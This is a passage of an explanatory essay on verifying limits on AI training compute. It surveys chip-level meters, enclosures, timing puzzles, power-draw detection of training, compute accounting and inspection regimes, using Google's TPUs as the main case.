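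This would slow urgent repairs. If engineers found a serious flaw on a Saturday, they would need an outsider available to examine and sign the repair. If both outsiders refused, Google might have to leave the flaw in place or switch the chips off.

Splitting the firmware key also can't correct a circuit designed to miscount. If the meter's hardware skips some operations, even correct firmware will sign the wrong total.

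### Enclosures and random removal

A *tamper-evident enclosure* records or reveals any attempt to reach the chip. It could be as simple as a numbered seal. Petrie and colleagues propose a self-erasing enclosure that might hold several AI chips, which would reduce the number of enclosures to make and inspect.

Enclosures would complicate repairs, and false alarms could be expensive. If an operator had a million chips costing $34,000 each, and false alarms destroyed one in a thousand every year, replacing them would cost $34 million a year. The operator might accept that more easily than losing a chip in the middle of a large training run. An enclosure also protects whatever its maker put inside, so if Google made both the enclosure and the meter, the enclosure could protect a meter built to give false readings.

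Inspectors could check what Google built by sending randomly chosen TPUs to a laboratory, which could compare each chip's security block and meter with the approved designs. The inspectors would have to take the chips from working servers without warning, because Google could prepare a special batch if it chose the samples itself.

The number of chips inspectors would need to examine would depend on how many TPUs Google had altered. If Google had altered every TPU, one would be enough, provided the laboratory could recognise the alteration. If it had altered only the chips used for one secret run, inspectors would need about 300, the same number an auditor would need to sample to find that run. Destroying 300 chips at $34,000 each would cost about $10 million.

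The examination could be much harder to pay for and staff. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and other modern AI chips are similarly complex, so a laboratory might examine only the parts that affect the evidence, and a designer could hide an alteration elsewhere. Removing chips for examination works best when the design is open, because the laboratory can then compare the chips with it. Supervised keys also help, because they let inspectors confirm that the chip in the laboratory is the one on the official list.

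### Puzzles for an untrusted chip

A verifier may be able to learn something from a chip without trusting its firmware, its keys or the server around it. Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of puzzle in which the verifier sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If other work is competing for the same parts of the chip, the answer usually takes longer.

- A search puzzle makes many processor threads look for an input that gives a particular kind of result. Adding threads shortens the search.
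- A delay puzzle requires a long series of calculations, each depending on the one before, so the chip can't do them all at once.
- A matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- A memory puzzle requires the chip to keep a large block of random data in its fast memory and use it to answer questions that arrive at unpredictable times.

The researchers tested the puzzles on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100. In one experiment, the memory puzzle filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory. The answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's slower memory. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model pushed part of the data out of the fast memory and caused a visible delay.

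The memory puzzle used little extra power because questions arrived only once a minute on average. But it occupied most of the memory, leaving less for lawful work. The other puzzles ran continuously, used much more power and slowed the models running beside them. The memory puzzle might therefore suit chips that an operator claims are idle. During a pause on training, a verifier could fill their memory with random data and check that it stayed there.

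Monfared and colleagues present the timings as clues, not proof. They did not set a threshold for raising an alarm or measure how often alarms would be false. A delay can show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

An operator could also have another chip answer the puzzle. Monfared and colleagues suggest using tiny rounding differences to identify the type of GPU, but two GPUs of the same model give the same pattern. If the verifier tested every declared chip at once, the operator would need an undeclared spare for each chip it wanted to hide. The method therefore depends on an accurate count of the operator's chips.

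For a TPU, the verifier would also need to know how fast the chip should respond. It could buy an H100 and measure its speed, but Google has long kept its TPUs in its own data centres. If the verifier relied on Google's figures, Google could understate the speed and use the spare capacity for other work. Sales of TPUs to outside companies may make independent measurements easier.

### No published results for in-house chips

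No published method for recognising training appears to cover Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA. Tests by Rahman and Tajdari suggest that results from Nvidia GPUs may not carry over to these chips. They tested a classifier on several GPUs, all made by Nvidia and all reporting the same types of readings. It was right more than 90% of the time when trained on one data-centre GPU and tested on another, but its accuracy often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one.

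A TPU arranges its arithmetic differently from a GPU, and its telemetry may not match Nvidia's. The extra energy training needs should still show up in that telemetry, so a classifier that detects training on TPUs seems possible. Researchers can rent TPUs and Trainium chips to collect examples, although they may not get all the readings the operator sees. Meta rents out no chips, so testing its MTIA chips would probably need its cooperation.

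### How much a self-built check is worth

Google could argue that its security deserves more credit. A chip takes years to design, so Google would have needed remarkable foresight to build a false meter into a TPU before any law required a true one. Broadcom helps produce the chips, and its engineers might notice a suspicious circuit. Anderson and colleagues also found that Google manages Borg Prime, its key store and the TPU hardware under separate procedures, which stop a single insider from compromising them. If Google protected a usage meter as carefully, falsifying it could require people from several teams, which would help guard against a small group acting without the company's approval.

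A meter that the operator builds itself could also leave evidence of cheating. An employee can falsify a spreadsheet by typing a different number, but falsifying a signed count requires altering firmware or hardware, which investigators could seize and examine. Under a law that attaches duties only to large models, the threat of a later investigation might be enough to deter cheating, especially if an outsider had to approve the meter's firmware.

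The difficulty for a regulator is that everyone involved in Google's procedures works for Google. These employees can stop a rogue colleague but might not stop a decision by the chief executive. A firmware change can also take effect long after the chip's designers have finished their work. Under a pause, evidence that investigators found a year later would come too late.

Regulators most need a check on in-house chips, because no tenant or chip vendor has separate records of the work. A check built by the operator gives the least assurance here, because the same company can falsify both the records and the meter. If in-house chips were exempt and only Nvidia's had to carry an independently controlled meter, a hyperscaler could avoid the meter by training on its own chips.

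Google could fairly object that choosing to make its own chips should not oblige it to hand over their designs. A regulator could start with less intrusive measures, such as outside approval of the firmware and an independent copy of the key records. For a rule that limits training itself, the regulator would also need at least one measurement that Google had no part in making.

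## Sensors and inspections outside the chip

A power meter on the cable that supplies a data centre could provide such a measurement. The regulator would choose and install the meter, which would work the same way whether the building held Nvidia GPUs or Google's TPUs. The operator would still decide what the chips did, but it couldn't tamper with the readings in software. If such checks were good enough, a regulator could manage without chip-level mechanisms.

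### Recognising training from its electricity use

Rahman and Tajdari recognised training from a GPU's own counters, which reach the verifier through the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp did much the same with measurements taken outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, sampling the current ten million times a second. The recordings covered training and inference for 17 language models, and 25 other activities, including an idle GPU. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

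Training is recognisable mainly because it regularly updates the model's weights, which inference does not do. Memory speed limits each update, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest one. Adding a test for the dip raised the figure for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

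The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If the same losses applied to a run that would otherwise need 38,000 H100s for 90 days, the operator would need between about 53,000 and 124,000 to finish in the same time. Even the larger number is only 2.5% of a fleet of five million. The experiment used a single GPU, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator using such probes would need access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

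A meter for a whole building would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated power readings. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. Power demand falls during each exchange, so the whole site's demand rises and falls rhythmically. Inference has no steady rhythm, because the mix of users' requests keeps changing. The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

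When the operator did not disguise its training, five minutes of meter readings, taken only twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers also tested eight kinds of disguise, and only extreme versions of one hid a large share of the training. At its strongest, it hid 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In small-scale tests, this kind of disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining runs, because nearly all of them looked too much like ordinary work to ever trigger an alarm.

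These figures come from a simulated data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to devise their own model of inference and have not compared that model with real readings. In the main tests, a single run also used 90% of the AI workload's peak power, so a large campus might need a meter for each building or row of racks.

Some lawful inference can also produce the rhythm that the method detects, and the method can't distinguish a secret training run from a declared one. Like Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, it would therefore work best during a pause.

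### Checking chips against a declaration

When some training is allowed, a verifier could instead check whether the chips are doing what the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The software learned the pattern of the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and standing idle), then flagged anything that looked different.

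The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training, even though it had not learned from examples of either. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The result depends on an honest and complete reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake. Including prohibited work in the reference was more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. An inspector would therefore have to witness the recording and later run some known training to check that the alarm still worked. Recording on only one day would not be enough, because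 a monitor using a single day's reference flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

A hyperscaler would be much harder to monitor than one GPU running a small model, because it runs many models and changes them often, and each new kind of work would need a recording. A single false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if each of a million GPUs produced one every 8.8 hours, there would be about 114,000 an hour. Inspectors would again have to look for connected groups of chips, and an alarm would still show only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation.

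None of these experiments measured how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work. They recommend combining the readings with other evidence, such as results from re-running the declared work.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running is central to *compute accounting*, in which the operator has to explain how it used all its computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could check the explanation:

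1. Inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure that nobody adds or removes any secretly.
2. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips do, including a transcript of each training run like the one in Shavit's scheme.
3. The verifier re-runs short samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and checks that the results match.
4. The verifier adds up the confirmed chip-hours and subtracts them from the total available. The operator passes if too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

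To rule out a 90-day run on 38,000 H100s, an operator with a million chips would have to account for more than 96% of its capacity, and one with five million for more than 99%.

The verifier could re-run one-thousandth of a million-chip fleet's work in its own data centre with about a thousand chips, which would cost $34 million at the H100's release price. It would be harder to build a site where an operator would be willing to send its code and models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest dividing control of it between the two parties. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the machines, so that it could trust the results. The operator would control what left the building, search staff for storage devices and block radio signals, so that nobody could take its secrets.

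Reaching 99% would still be difficult. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so in Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer might declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A successful re-run also can confirm the declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would use sensors to look for additional work, but they think outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. At the largest operators, a small share of computing is enough to train a frontier model.

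Separate accounts for each building would help. In a building with 100,000 chips, a run on 38,000 would use 38% of the capacity, which would be hard for a verifier to miss. Spreading the run across several sites would weaken this check.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to clear many chips of suspicion without learning what they do. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users, but not the updates that chips constantly exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year.

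Google could not use this arrangement for chips that train its declared models, and it might hamper services that handle images or video. Training methods that need less communication could also defeat it. But with existing equipment, it could greatly reduce the number of chips that need closer checking.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues place sensors and re-running within a larger scheme of six largely independent layers.

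| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-running | Measurements are imprecise |
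| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Employees who give something away | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Only the first layer depends on functions in the AI chip. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but the technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. They would also protect the others, because the engineers needed to defeat a sensor or a chip-level meter might report the attempt. A large AI project can involve many potential whistleblowers. Google's first Gemini paper lists 1,254 contributors, although projects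 will probably need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose is closely related to a network tap. Who designs it and who can inspect it matter more than its distance from the AI chip. An AI chip's designer has commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and few outsiders can examine such a complex design. A separate device can be slower, simpler and open to inspection by both sides.

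### Access, secrecy and cost

Checks outside the chip require someone to visit the site. Reading a building's power meter requires the least access, while using probes that measure electric current might require inspectors to open every server. A chip can send a signed report to a regulator anywhere in the world, although inspectors would still have to check some chips for tampering.

Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can make up for immature technology. For instance, an inspector who can read the operator's code can find out what the chips are doing without new hardware. This approach would suit a domestic regulator with evaluators already working inside Google. China and the United States would be much less willing to let each other's inspectors read the code of their best models.

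Two sensor readings a second from a whole building reveal little about a model, but faster measurements closer to the chip are riskier. Researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct parts of AI models and even users' text. A foreign government could also hide a transmitter in a sensor. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open designs, take random devices apart and keep the sensors off the internet. If the verifier taps the network, it can't interpret encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

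Chip-level mechanisms could reveal much less than external sensors and inspections, and some designs could hide even the total amount of computation. For rivals that guard their models closely, this is one of the best reasons to develop chip-level mechanisms.

For chips already in use, adding outside sensors is likely to be cheaper than replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements may require a device for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but leave more room for error. If a device cost $500 including installation, equipping five million chips would cost $2.5 billion, about 1.5% of the chips' cost at $34,000 each. Replacing 4 million H100s if their security features proved flawed would cost $120 billion at Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 each. A function built into future chips could be much cheaper per chip, but it would take years to cover most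 of a fleet.

### Sensors on in-house accelerators

Outside sensors have their clearest advantage when the operator designs its own chips. A regulator can measure a TPU's electricity use without Google supplying a key or approving any firmware, and a false meter inside the TPU would not affect the reading.

However, nobody has shown that the new methods, or Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, work on a TPU. The check against a declaration may be the easiest to adapt, because the verifier makes the reference recording on the operator's own chips rather than needing examples from elsewhere. The rhythm in a building's power use should also appear with TPUs if they alternate between computing and exchanging results, but someone would have to test this at a real site.

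Re-running Google's work in a trusted data centre would bring back part of the trust problem if the data centre used TPUs, because a hidden function in them could falsify the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. The verifier could also run a few of the operator's chips on its own premises, with processors and network equipment from other suppliers, and compare the results with those from different hardware. Simulating the chip in software would avoid the need for a TPU, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 10,000 times, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

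### If the inspectors have to leave

If Google locks out an American regulator's inspectors, the regulator can ask a court to order their return and treat the refusal as an offence in itself. If the US government wanted the secret run to go ahead, it could withdraw the inspectors and ignore their sensors, but it could also ignore a domestic chip-level meter.

A treaty partner has fewer options. Baker and colleagues, like Shavit, would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. The other state would know at once that something was wrong, but it might not be able to act in time. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later. A state that expelled AI inspectors could finish a frontier training run in three months.

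A chip that only measures its work would not help much more, because the state could disconnect it from the network the day the inspectors left. National intelligence might still produce some evidence, since it doesn't depend on the state's cooperation.

A licence requirement built into the chip would continue to work after the inspectors had left. If the chips needed a new licence every week, the other state could withhold it and stop them before a 90-day run was a tenth complete. No outside sensor can do that, but few governments would give a rival the power to stop their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a small group of the operator's own chips would issue the licences while the verifier monitored their communications. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one, so this version would offer no protection once the inspectors had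 left.

Even the stronger licence would have to withstand engineers who had unsupervised access to the chips and enough of them to destroy many in the attempt. If removing the licence took six months, the other state would have that long to respond.
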